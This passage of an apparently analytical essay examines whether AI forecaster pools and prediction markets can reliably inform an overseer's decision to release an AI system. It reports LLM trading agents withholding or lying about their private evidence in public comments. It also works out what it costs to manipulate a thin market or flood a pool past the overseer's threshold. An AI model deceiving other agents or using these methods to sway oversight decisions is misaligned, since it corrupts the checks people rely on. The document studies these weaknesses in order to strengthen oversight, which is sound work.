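The figure of 442 needs some qualification because the analysis compared entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was not in the prompt. That price had a Brier score of 0.077, while the older price in the prompt scored 0.084, so an entry that copied the older price would have scored worse than the benchmark. It is fairer to compare entries with the older price's score, which 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard failed to beat. About half the questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for improvement.

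Resemblance to the price doesn't prove copying either. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, and an accurate forecaster will often land near an accurate price. ForecastBench's own baseline models provide better evidence because they answered the same questions with and without the price. Their median score rose from 51.5 without the price to 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

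A pool that follows a market can't serve as an independent check on it. Suppose the contract on the release trades at 8 cents, and the overseer asks a hundred AI forecasters to check that price. Their own evidence suggests 3%, but each gives the price 80% of the weight, so the pool comes out at 7%. The overseer sees two numbers above the threshold and delays the release, although the forecasters' own evidence favoured it. If the price is too high, as Dickerson and colleagues found was common for technology questions, most of the error carries over to the pool.

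The obvious remedy is to hide the market price from the model. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) proposes a test in which the model sees the question but not the outside forecast. The model adds value if its disagreements with that forecast help to correct the forecast's errors. Some systems have passed tests of this general kind. For example, the pool of AIA forecasts and market prices beat either one alone. On ForecastBench's market questions, Alur and colleagues even found that the price added nothing to the AI system's forecasts.

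Leaving the price out of the prompt may not be enough if the model can search for it. Even a model that has never seen the price may make the same mistakes as the people who set it. Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' average errors in five subject areas and those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release. The models may have learned the errors from the same news and commentary that misled the humans, although five subjects are too few to be sure.

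If the copiers trade, the market may end up copying its own price. A trader whose belief equals the price has no reason to bet, so if 95 of 100 equally wealthy traders are copiers, the other five set the price, and it reflects only their evidence.

Copying an old price also slows the market's response to new evidence. Suppose the price equals the traders' mean estimate, ninety of a hundred traders adopt the last price they saw, and a failed safety test raises the other ten's estimate from 2% to 20%. The price rises from 2 cents to 3.8 in the first round and 5.4 in the second, and crosses the overseer's threshold only in the third. If all hundred traders copied, the price would stay at 2 cents.

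Similar traders don't always make a market worse. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a simulation in which the price followed an asset's underlying value more closely as copies of one language model replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But those agents responded to the gap between the price and that value, which agents in a market on an AI release can't do because they have no known value to compare the price with.

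### What agreement shows

Forecasts that agree closely can all be wrong. Close agreement among runs of one model shows only that the model's randomness has little effect on the answer, and close agreement among different models shows only that the choice of model has little effect. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that the scores and disagreements of a panel of AI judges can't reveal an error common to all of them without an outside reference or a further assumption. For forecasters, the outside reference would be a record of outcomes on similar questions.

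In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested agreement across 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions and concluded that a model's consistency is only sometimes a sign of correctness. Discussion can make agreement even less informative. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had models debate for three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the team's shared error hardly changed.

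The number of forecasters on each side of a disagreement can mislead in the same way. Suppose the ninety forecasts of 2% all come from one model and the ten forecasts of 30% from another, and mistakes have a correlation of 0.9 within each group and none between the groups. The ninety then count as 1.11 independent forecasters and the ten as 1.10. Weighting the groups by these numbers gives a linear pool of about 16% and a log-odds pool of about 8.5%. The overseer delays under either formula, whereas both formulas led to a release when every forecaster had equal weight.

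Giving the two groups equal weight relies on the assumption that they are equally accurate. Chetlapalli and colleagues gave each of their three groups one vote, and this did no better overall than a vote of all 25 models. If the ten forecasts of 30% come from a faulty scaffold, equal weight would make the pooled forecast much worse.

To judge this, the overseer needs to know which model produced each forecast and what it had read. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting how diverse the models are and how much their evidence overlaps. They also cite research in which agents were less likely to follow one another when they received different evidence than when they all read the same material.

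Using models from several developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share e of false claims and their errors have correlation r, both accept a share

e² + re(1 − e).

If each model's error rate, e, is 10%, the chance that both accept a false claim is 1% when their errors are independent, 4.2% when the correlation is 0.36 and 3.3% when it is 0.26. In one test, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family of models and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The actual rates at which both models accepted a false claim were 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another way of reading the models' judgments, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

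Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that can be run before outcomes are known. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true. If two models both accept both claims, they share at least one error. An overseer could adapt this by asking separately for the probability of an incident and the probability of no incident. If most of the forecasters give 8% and 80%, their answers add up to 88% instead of 100%, so they share a fault. The check finds only contradictions, so forecasters that give 2% and 98% would pass even if the true probability of an incident were 20%.

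## Whether trading brings out what each AI agent knows

Forecasters that have read the same evidence can share its errors. Combining forecasts is also hard when forecasters have different evidence, because averaging can't reliably get everything they know into one number. A market might, because traders can infer from the price what earlier traders knew. If they infer correctly, the full-information reading holds, and the price is the best estimate from all their evidence together.

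### How a price can combine evidence

Suppose three AI agents work for organizations that can't share their documents. One has the developer's test logs, another has an insurer's incident reports, and the third has a cloud provider's usage data. Each source has a 50% chance of containing a warning sign, independently of the others, and a serious incident will follow the release only if all three contain one. The agents take turns trading a contract that pays $1 if the incident happens, and each moves the price to its own estimate of the probability.

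Suppose all three sources contain a warning sign. The agent with the test logs sees one, estimates a 25% chance of an incident and moves the price to 25 cents. Without a warning sign, it would have moved the price to zero, so the agent with the incident reports can tell from the price that the test logs contain one. It has found one too, so it moves the price to 50 cents. The agent with the usage data can tell from this price that both other sources contain warning signs. It has also found one, so it moves the price to $1. If the overseer had asked each agent for a probability based only on its own source, all three would have said 25%.

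If the usage data contained no warning sign, the last agent would move the price from 50 cents to zero, and the overseer would go ahead with the release. The average of the three separate beliefs would be 17%, so an overseer who relied on it would delay a release that couldn't cause an incident.

### When trading can't combine the evidence

Now suppose a safety filter works only with the model version it was built for, so an incident happens if a new model has the old filter or an old model has the new one. One agent knows the model's version and another knows the filter's. Each of the two mismatches occurs in 2% of releases, and each of the two matches occurs in 48%.

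An agent that sees a new model knows that 2 of every 50 new models have the wrong filter, so it estimates a 4% chance of an incident. It would estimate 4% for an old model too, and the other agent estimates 4% whichever filter it sees. The price therefore stays at 4 cents, and nobody learns anything from it. Because 4% is below the overseer's 6% threshold, the overseer approves every release. Over 1,000 releases, the 40 incidents cost 4,000. An overseer who knew both the model and filter versions would delay only those 40 releases, at a cost of 240.

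The price of 4 cents is calibrated and equals the mean belief, so it satisfies two of the three readings, but it reflects none of the agents' combined information. Extremizing the forecasts away from the base rate doesn't help, because both already equal it.

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, calls a contract non-separable if traders can get stuck in this way. This means that under some set of starting beliefs, every trader expects the same value, whatever it has seen, even though the contract might turn out to be worth something else. Otherwise, the contract is separable.

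An equivalent test uses votes. Each trader gets a positive or negative vote that depends only on the price and what that trader has seen. The contract is separable if, for every possible price, the votes can be set so that their total is positive whenever the contract is worth more than the price and negative whenever it is worth less. For the contract on three warning signs, a vote of +1 for a warning and −3 for no warning works at any price between zero and $1, because the total is 3 if all three sources contain a warning and at most −1 otherwise.

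No set of four votes, one each for a new model, an old model, a new filter and an old filter, works for the mismatch contract. The totals for the two mismatched releases would both have to be positive, and together they add up to the sum of all four votes. The totals for the two matched releases would both have to be negative, but they add up to the same sum, which can't be both positive and negative.

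Ostrovsky shows that a contract is separable if its value rises with the sum of the traders' signals, or if it pays out in only one possible state of the world. So a contract is separable if it is on an incident that happens when enough risk factors are present, but it may not be if it depends on how two facts interact.

### Ostrovsky's theorem

The theorem covers traders who may hide or misrepresent what they know if that is profitable. It describes equilibria, in which no trader can expect to gain by changing its strategy alone. If the contract is separable, then in every equilibrium the price converges, as trading nears its end, to the value that the traders' combined information implies. If the contract is non-separable, then for at least one set of starting beliefs there is an equilibrium in which the price does not converge to that value.

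The proof uses a hypothetical observer who sees only the trades and whose beliefs must eventually settle. Suppose they settle while the contract's value is still in doubt. Separability then means that some trader has a good chance of holding information that makes the price look wrong, so that trader could expect to profit by trading, however late it is. Passing up that profit wouldn't be the trader's best strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

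*Designing Informative Securities* (2012) extends the theorem to markets with several contracts, which suggests a remedy for the mismatch. The overseer could add a contract that pays $1 if the model is new. The agent that knows the model's version would move that contract's price to $0 or $1, and the agent that knows the filter's version could then tell whether the two match.

Another remedy is to let agents look for more evidence. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) shows that as the cost of new information falls, markets can combine the evidence for nearly all contracts. In the mismatch example, the price of 4 cents is always wrong, so an agent that knew the model's version would profit from looking up the filter's version if the search were cheap enough.

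Slightly different starting beliefs would also help in theory. Suppose a new model with the old filter occurs in 2.1% of releases and an old model with the new filter in 1.9%. The agent that knows the model's version would move the price to 4.2 cents for a new model and 3.8 cents for an old one. A perfectly rational partner could read the version from that difference. But real agents are unlikely to know the frequencies that precisely, and a single careless trade would hide the difference.

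### What the theorem assumes about the traders

The traders in Ostrovsky's model start with the same beliefs about how likely each state of the world is, know what kind of evidence the others have, and care only about expected profit. They also have unlimited opportunities to trade and correctly anticipate one another's strategies. In the three-source example, the last agent must know what the second agent's trade implies and that the second agent understood the first agent's trade.

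These assumptions matter even for separable contracts. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed that markets in these contracts can fail to bring out what traders know when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity. The final price can then depend on the opening price, and their prediction market experiment confirmed this. Imprecise beliefs seem likely when the question is about a new kind of AI system.

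The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the price will be right. Ostrovsky cites work by Dimitrov and Sami showing that when traders' signals are independent, as in the example of the three sources, trading honestly at every turn is generally not an equilibrium, because a trader may gain by withholding information until later. The price an overseer reads before trading ends may therefore not reflect everything the agents know.

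### Testing AI agents with private evidence

Galanis tested whether AI agents can reason well enough for this to work. Three agents traded in each market, with £1,000 each and one, two or three turns apiece. The prompt gave them the trading history and showed how far various trades would move the price, so they didn't have to do that arithmetic themselves. The questions were about a company's profits, but they translate directly into warning signs in three sources:

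| Level | The contract pays if | What the sources contain | Prices if everyone reasons perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two sources contain a warning | Three warnings | 75, 100, 100 cents |
| Medium | All three do | Two warnings | 25, 50, 0 cents |
| Hard | All three do | Three warnings | 25, 50, 100 cents |
| Very hard | Exactly two do | Three warnings | 50, 50, 0 cents |

Each agent sees one source at the first three levels and two at the hardest, where the problem becomes a version of a well-known logic puzzle. The first agent sees warnings in the incident reports and the usage data. Given those warnings, the contract pays only if the test logs, which this agent can't see, are clean, so the agent moves the price to 50 cents. The second agent sees warnings in the test logs and the usage data, also puts the probability at 50%, and leaves the price unchanged.

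The third agent sees warnings in the test logs and the incident reports, and it must infer from the unchanged price whether the usage data contains one too. If the usage data had been clean, the second agent would have inferred from the first agent's price of 50 cents, rather than zero, that the incident reports contained a warning. It would then have known that there were exactly two warnings and moved the price to $1. The price didn't move, so the usage data must also contain a warning. All three sources therefore contain warnings, and the contract is worthless.

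All four contracts are separable, so the theorem predicts success at every level. Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, from small open-weight ones to Gemini 3 Flash. The median market gave the correct outcome a probability near 1 at the two easier levels, 0.73 at the hard level and 0.5 at the hardest.

The table uses average Brier scores because medians don't show how badly some markets went wrong. It compares these scores with the score that a plain average of the agents' separate beliefs would have received if each agent had correctly worked out what its own evidence implied. The last column covers 576 markets that Galanis ran in April with three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

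| Level | Average of separate beliefs | January markets | April markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Hard | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Very hard | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

In January, trading beat the plain average only at the hard level. Even that may have been partly luck, because Galanis used one fixed combination of signals per level, and the weaker agents tended to finish near 75 cents at both harder levels, although the contract was worth $1 at one and nothing at the other. In April, trading beat the average at every level except the hardest. So a market seems worth running only if the agents are good at this kind of reasoning, although weak agents might also have misjudged their own evidence if they had been asked for a probability instead.

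Among the January teams, those with more capable agents did better mainly because fewer of their markets ended with almost all the probability on the wrong answer. Galanis measured capability with an index on which the teams ranged from 7 to 46. Going from the bottom to the top of that range was associated with a fall of 8.6 in average log loss, but with no significant difference in the median market.

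### Why talking didn't help

In half of the set-ups, the agents could post public comments, and they could have solved every level by stating what they had seen. But comments had no significant effect on accuracy, and neither did longer markets or a prompt to plan for future rounds. The experiment was large enough to detect fairly small effects of comments and market length on average accuracy, but it could have missed a modest effect of the planning prompt.

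One reason comments didn't help may be that the agents held information back. Their private explanations averaged 83.5 words, while their public comments averaged 40. Galanis had another model judge whether each comment revealed the agent's signal, withheld it or lied about it. Withholding and lying were more common at the three harder levels than at the easy one.

Markets could last 3, 6 or 9 rounds, and the agents were more open in those rounds even when they knew the market would last nine. The first two agents in the trading order didn't become more open on their last turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest. So the secrecy doesn't look like a well-planned strategy. In another 1,728 markets, Galanis told the agents about the earlier results, including that comments made no difference. The agents became more secretive and no more accurate.

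An operator who controls all the agents could instruct them to disclose their evidence instead of trading on it. That isn't possible when the agents belong to organizations with secrets to protect, which is also when a market would be most useful.

### A price of 50 cents can mean two things

The April models did better than the January models at the first three levels. At the hardest level, about the same share of markets ended within 10 cents of the right answer (19% in January and 17% in April), and the main change was in the kind of error. The share that ended within 10 cents of the wrong answer fell from 30% to 10%, while the share that ended between 40 and 60 cents rose from 38% to 66%.

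A price that stops near 50 cents does traders little harm, but it misleads anyone reading it as a forecast, because it could mean either that the combined evidence is evenly balanced or that the agents failed to combine it. At the hardest level, each agent also believes 50% from its own evidence, so a market that ends there is no more informative than the plain average. An overseer with a 6% threshold would delay the release, even though the agents' combined evidence shows that it is safe.

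Confident errors also persisted. At the hard level, 19% of the April markets ended with a price below 10 cents, although the contract was certain to pay. The four most capable January teams made this error slightly less often, in 16% of markets. In the overseer's case, the same error would mean a price near zero when all three sources contained a warning sign.

Developers have released stronger models since April, and the best of them may now be able to solve the puzzle. An operator could test its own agents by giving them artificial evidence with a known answer and letting them trade.

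### Human traders have similar trouble

Prices in human markets also leave out much of what traders know. In *How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices*, Page and Siemroth (2021) studied experimental markets in which the researchers knew exactly what information each trader had. Prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. According to Galanis, the data came from 664 markets in five studies.

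People also find it hard to reason through several levels of other people's reasoning. Galanis cites an experiment by Kneeland in which 93% of people behaved rationally, but only 44% reasoned to a third level and 22% to a fourth. So the AI agents of early 2026 failed at about the same level as many people do.

A steady price isn't evidence that trading has brought out what each agent knows. In experiments that Shachat and Srinivasan (2022) describe in *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, prices were uncorrelated with the assets' true values but not very volatile. They had settled around norms that the traders developed among themselves.

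### Asking for a stake instead of a trade

In a wagering mechanism, each forecaster reports a probability and a stake once, without having to interpret prices, and the operator averages the probabilities using the stakes as weights. After the outcome, each forecaster wins or loses money in proportion to its stake, depending on whether it scored better or worse than the others. In a standard version, a forecaster should stake as much as it can if it expects to beat the average and nothing otherwise, so its stake reveals little about how much it knows.

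Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose a different payout:

w(s − b − cw).

Here w is the forecaster's stake, s is its score (higher is better), b is a benchmark based on the other forecasters' reports, and c is a constant that the operator chooses. A forecaster that expects to beat the benchmark by A expects a payout of wA − cw², which is largest when w = A/(2c). Its best stake is therefore proportional to its expected advantage, and zero if it expects none. A forecaster does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do, because s is a proper score and the forecaster's own report doesn't affect b. The operator may have to subsidize the payouts, but the possible loss is limited.

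A forecaster can expect an advantage it doesn't have, though. Suppose each of the overseer's original hundred forecasters knows what the others forecast but is sure that its own figure is right. Under the Brier score, a forecaster at 2% and one at 30% each expect to beat the other by the square of the gap between their forecasts, or 0.078. The ten at 30% disagree with most of the pool, while the ninety at 2% disagree with only ten members. If the benchmark is the stake-weighted average of the other forecasters' scores, each of the ten stakes about three times as much as each of the ninety. The pooled forecast rises from 4.8% to about 9%, and the overseer delays the release, whether the ten found a real test report or shared a faulty scaffold.

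Luo and colleagues address this by training each model to set its stakes. A small network takes the model's internal state as input and learns from past payouts when the model tends to beat the others. They tested the method with four small open-weight models, mostly on questions with fixed answers. In one test, four copies of a medical model answered questions about research papers, and only one copy, chosen at random each time, saw the relevant abstract. A plain average of their answers was right 72% of the time. Weighting the average by stake raised this to 87%, almost the same as the informed copy alone.

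The probabilities were less reliable than the answers. Expected calibration error in that test rose from 2.3 points with the plain average to 9.8 points with stakes. An error that large would make the forecasts hard to use with a 6% threshold, although a correction fitted to past results might reduce it.

Another test used artificial forecasting questions on which the evidence often made the right forecast less certain. Weighting the copies by their confidence gave worse results than a plain average, because the uninformed copies were more confident than the informed one. When the copies were weighted by their stakes, the informed copy always got the most weight. The typical gap between the pooled and correct probabilities fell from 33 points to 9 with four copies, but only from 41 to 24 with twelve, since many small stakes from uninformed copies add up. The networks also need many settled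 questions, which are scarce for AI incidents.

Stakes can identify an agent that has the decisive document, but they can't combine evidence from several documents. In the example with three warning signs, the pooled forecast would stay at 25% whatever the agents staked. A single agent allowed to read all three sources could find the answer just by counting the warning signs.

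## Thin markets and deliberate distortion

A developer that wants to release its system may care more about the price of the contract than about winning the bet. In a thin market, where a small order moves the price a lot, the developer may be able to push the price to the level it wants with a few dollars. People can also distort a pool without trading, by entering extra forecasts or planting false evidence.

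### What it costs to move a price

A market with few traders usually needs an automated market maker, because a trader may otherwise have nobody to trade with. A common design is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007) described in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. The AI agents in Galanis's experiment traded under this rule.

Let y and n be the numbers of Yes and No contracts that the market maker has sold. It keeps track of a cost function,

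C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

and charges each trader the amount by which the trade raises C. The price of a Yes contract is

π = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

The constant b is the liquidity parameter. The larger it is, the more contracts someone has to buy to move the price by a given amount.

The denominator of the price equals e^(C/b), so C = y − b ln π. Someone who pushes the price down from p to r buys only No contracts. This leaves y unchanged, so the trade costs

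b ln(p/r).

If the event happens, the No contracts are worthless and the buyer loses this whole amount. If it doesn't happen, the same steps with n in place of y give a profit of b ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)). In both cases, as *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) points out, the trader's profit is the logarithmic score of the new price minus that of the old one. If p was the correct probability, the expected loss is therefore

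b [p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))].

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the manipulated probability, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are.

Suppose b is $100, the price is 10 cents, which matches the true 10% chance of an incident, and the developer wants to lower it to 2 cents. It buys 169 No contracts for $161. If there is an incident it loses the $161, and otherwise it gains $8.52, so its expected loss is $8.43. But the overseer releases the system at any price below 6 cents, so the developer only needs to lower the price to 5.9 cents, which ties up $53 and has an expected loss of $1.27. If a delay would cost the developer $6 million, that loss is trivial.

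The developer takes even this loss only if it holds its contracts until the question is settled. Under this rule, the cost of moving the price from one level to another doesn't depend on the sequence of trades, a property that *LOPMM* (2026) calls path independence. So if nobody else trades, the developer can wait until the overseer has read the price, then sell its contracts back and recover all of its money except any fees.

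The operator can raise b, which raises the cost of manipulation in proportion but also raises the operator's maximum loss. That loss is b ln 2 when a market opens at 50 cents, or $69 in this example. To make the push to 5.9 cents cost $6 million in expectation, b would have to be about $470 million, and the operator could lose up to $330 million. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) describes the same trade-off for ordinary platforms. If b is too small, tiny trades move the price a lot, and if it is too large, prices barely move and the operator underwrites a large subsidy. Opening the market at a base rate of 5% would raise the maximum loss to b ln 20, or $300 with b at $100.

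### Why manipulation might correct itself

The developer's expected loss is another trader's expected gain. Once the price is at 2 cents, a trader who knows the right probability is 10% can buy 169 Yes contracts for $8.52 and expect to get $16.95 back.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models this incentive in a market where one trader, the manipulator, also cares what the price is. Greater uncertainty among the other traders about which price the manipulator wants can make prices more accurate on average, because it raises the returns to being informed. The blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* explains that a manipulator's trades are unrelated to the contract's value, so the manipulator is in effect giving money away, which attracts informed traders. The post adds that manipulation does make the price less accurate if everyone else's actions stay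 the same.

Early laboratory tests supported the argument. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in which some traders earned more if the typical price was high. The other traders knew that these traders would push the price up and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who saw only the market and had to guess what the asset was worth. Some traders earned a bonus for each observer who guessed a particular value. They tried to influence the price, but according to Deck and colleagues the observers' guesses were no less accurate.

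This works in the overseer's market only if some traders have enough money to correct the price, enough knowledge to see that it is wrong, and enough time to act before the overseer reads it.

Fully correcting the developer's push takes only $8.52, but a cautious trader will stop earlier. A trader with logarithmic utility, $100 and a belief of 10% would stop buying at about 5.2 cents, because the remaining profit would no longer justify the risk. At that price, the overseer would still release the system. With $1,000, the same trader would raise the price to 8.8 cents.

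Pushes in the other direction are harder to correct. Suppose the right price is 2 cents and a competitor, hoping for a delay, pushes it to 10. The competitor pays $8.52 and loses $5.13 in expectation. Moving the price back ties up $161 until the question is settled, for an expected profit of $5.13, or about 3%. So at low probabilities a false alarm costs little to create, and traders have only a Small return to gain by correcting it.

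Traders with the necessary knowledge may also be scarce. Galanis cites a 2024 study in which Bossaerts and colleagues examined real prediction markets that used the same scoring rule. Informed traders were a small minority, and markets that included them forecast better than markets that didn't.

AI traders that treat the price as evidence make this problem worse. If a trader estimates 10% from its own research but gives 80% of the weight to a manipulated price of 2 cents, its final estimate is 3.6% and it won't buy above 3.6 cents.

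AI agents can at least watch a market continuously. Galanis opened markets at 30, 50 or 70 cents to test whether agents could recover from a misleading starting price. The starting price had no detectable effect on average accuracy, but it did matter at the hardest level, where the agents had trouble working out what the price should be. This is only partly reassuring, because a manipulator's trade may seem to reflect what a trader knows, while an opening price carries no such information.

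### Tests at racetracks and in election markets

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. He compared each horse with another that had similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds, but their net effect on other people's betting was close to zero. Some bettors seem to have taken the large bets as a sign of inside knowledge while others did not, and their reactions roughly offset each other. Unlike the overseer's market, a racetrack has many bettors, and the result is known within minutes.

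Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied three election markets. In 2000, one of the researchers made 11 planned trades in the Iowa Electronic Markets, choosing the direction from a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index so that it would be unrelated to news. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading, and were made late in the evening, when few people were watching. On average, half of the price change disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. The effects of trades later in the campaign took about a day to disappear, even though the market had grown.

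Their second case was an attack on the TradeSports market in October 2004. A single trader pushed the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. The effect was no longer statistically detectable a few minutes later. But the attack got widespread press coverage and involved only about $20,000, while a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* would have cost $200,000. A similar attack could distort a release decision if the overseer checked the price during those few minutes. It would have almost no effect on a price averaged over several weeks.

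Rhode and Strumpf also studied election betting in New York from 1880 to 1944, using newspaper accusations of manipulation to identify possible attacks. Prices in presidential races usually returned to their earlier range within days. When Rhode and Strumpf included races for governor and mayor, prices were still above that range five days after an alleged attack by Democrats, which suggests that the effects lasted longer in those races. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the Iowa trades because some of the accusations may have been false and real news may have moved some of the prices.

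### Random trades in 817 markets

Eleven trades are too few to detect a small effect that lasts for weeks. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on Manifold, where traders bet play money that they could convert into donations to charity. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups, raising the price by 5 percentage points in one, lowering it by 5 in another and leaving the third alone. They excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units of play money to move this far, so moving a price never cost more than about $2.

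| Time after the trades | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the original gap that had disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

If the overseer's contract behaved like those in the experiment, a push from 8 cents to 3 would leave it at about 4.3 cents after a week and 5.2 cents after 60 days. The system would go ahead even though the original price would have meant a delay. Many of the experiment's questions were about AI, but its cost limit excluded many markets with prices close to 0 or 100, so it provides less evidence about prices around 6 cents than about those nearer the middle.

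Markets recovered better when they had more traders or a second forecast to compare against, as the self-correction argument implies. In markets with at least the median number of traders, a third of the gap disappeared within a week, compared with 17% in the rest. When the same question was also on Metaculus, 47% disappeared, compared with 23% for other questions. This difference is plausible because traders with a second estimate have less reason to believe the manipulated price, but it was only marginally significant (p = 0.096). Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 each, only 37% of the gap disappeared in the first week.

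Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations suggest that prices may never fully recover from manipulation, even if it fools nobody. They gave 11 traders with logarithmic utility 100 units of money each and beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100%. After the price was pushed from 50 to 55 cents, it returned only about 40% of the way before settling, because the traders didn't have enough money to undo the push. The price recovered further with more traders, but it didn't recover at all when traders fully adopted the current price as their belief.

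Play money may give people too little reason to correct a price, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 Manifold markets where winnings could be converted into dollars. They pushed each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again recovered only partly over about a week. The recovery seemed faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was small and the markets were more active.

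Differences in the number of traders and the size of the push help reconcile the two sets of results. Rhode and Strumpf studied busy markets, including one with about a thousand active traders, while the Manifold markets had an average of 27 traders at the time of the push. The TradeSports attack was also so large that it was obviously suspicious. A 5-point change looks like an ordinary response to news, which Rasooly and Rozzi think helped their distortions last. A contract on one AI release would probably have few traders, and a developer would have good reason to keep its push modest.

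A rich manipulator can sometimes hold a price in place in a busy market too. On the night of the 2012 US presidential election, one trader on the exchange Intrade spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes on orders that kept Barack Obama's price at about 70 while it rose on another exchange, Betfair. When the trader paused, Intrade's price quickly caught up. The trader lost almost $7 million over the campaign. Rasooly and Rozzi cite this as an apparent manipulation attempt, although the trader may just have believed that Mitt Romney would win. Anyone comparing the two exchanges could see that something was wrong, but a contract on an AI release might trade on only one exchange.

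### A manipulator with a third of the money

Deck and colleagues argued that earlier laboratory manipulators had been too weak because they lost their own money when they pushed prices the wrong way. In their own experiment, eight ordinary traders each received a clue about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100, and the clues were right two-thirds of the time. In 16 of the 20 rounds, a manipulator who knew the answer also traded, with a third of all the money in the market. Trading losses did not reduce the manipulator's pay, which depended only on how much a separate group of forecasters watching the market invested in the wrong answer.

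The correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all eight clues was 0.69 in a session without manipulators, 0.59 in another where the traders had more money, and 0.02 in the session with manipulators. Forecasters with no previous experience did worse than they would have by ignoring the market, and their investments had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth.

The manipulators also made money on their trades in almost 70% of the rounds they played, although this didn't affect their pay. They knew the right answer, as a developer might, so they could profit by trading against people who didn't. This undermines the assumption that a manipulator must subsidize everyone else.

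Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, so the eight traders in the last session may have been worse at combining their clues. The researchers also deliberately gave the manipulator every advantage. But a developer facing a delay that would cost it millions could easily have a third of the money in a thin market and would care little about its trading losses.

The difference between the number of outstanding offers to buy and to sell still helped to predict the answer, and the best forecasters used it. The manipulators took part in 57% of the trades but made only 22% of the offers. This measure isn't available in a market that uses only an automated market maker, because traders there don't post offers to one another.

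### Trading volume, apparent insiders and settlement

Heavy trading isn't good evidence that a market is hard to distort. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, rounds with a manipulator averaged 26 trades, compared with 16 in the others. People can also inflate the volume by trading with themselves or with an ally, which is called wash trading. Rhode and Strumpf found 27 newspaper accusations of staged bets between allies, or of offers that the bettor withdrew when someone accepted. The alleged tactics had little or no effect on the odds, but staged bets would still have made the market look busier than it was. The amount of money needed to push the price across the overseer's threshold is more informative than the trading volume.

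Trading on inside information can make a price more accurate, but a manipulator can imitate it. The Iowa market had two related contracts on the election, and Rhode and Strumpf sometimes traded in both, as someone with inside knowledge might. In those cases, the effect on prices lasted about a day instead of a few hours, though the estimate is imprecise. In a market on an AI release, traders would expect the developer's employees to know more than other traders, so a large bet that no incident would occur might look well informed, especially if it came from someone known to work there.

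The rule for settling a contract can distort its price without any manipulation. The Iowa contract on the winner of the 2000 election paid out on the national popular vote, not on who became president. When television networks announced early in the morning that Bush had won, the price of his contract rose to nearly a dollar, although it was already clear that he was losing the popular vote. Many traders had apparently misunderstood what they were betting on. A contract on a "serious incident" is even easier to misunderstand, and a developer with influence over what counts as serious could distort the price without trading. On Manifold, the person who creates a market usually decides how it settles.

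### Extra entries in an open pool

In a pool that anyone can join, an attacker can enter many copies of the same forecaster. The number needed to change the decision depends on the pooling rule. The table below shows how many extra forecasts of 99% would lead to a delay if added to the overseer's original hundred forecasts, of which ninety are 2% and ten are 30%. It also shows how many extra forecasts of 1% would lead to a release if added to a different pool of a hundred forecasts, all of 8%.

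| Pooling rule | Copies at 99% needed to cause a delay | Copies at 1% needed to cause a release |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2 | 41 |
| Log-odds pool | 12 | 17 |
| Linear pool without the highest and lowest tenth | 12 | 49 |
| Median | 80 | 100 |

A linear pool at about 6% is easy to push up and fairly hard to push down, because 99% is much further from 6% than 1% is. The log-odds pool is more balanced, as long as the operator limits how extreme a forecast can be.

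The median resists distortion best, but like trimming, it ignores the ten forecasts of 30%. Neither rule can distinguish ten honest dissenters from ten copies of a dishonest forecaster, because both use only the numbers.

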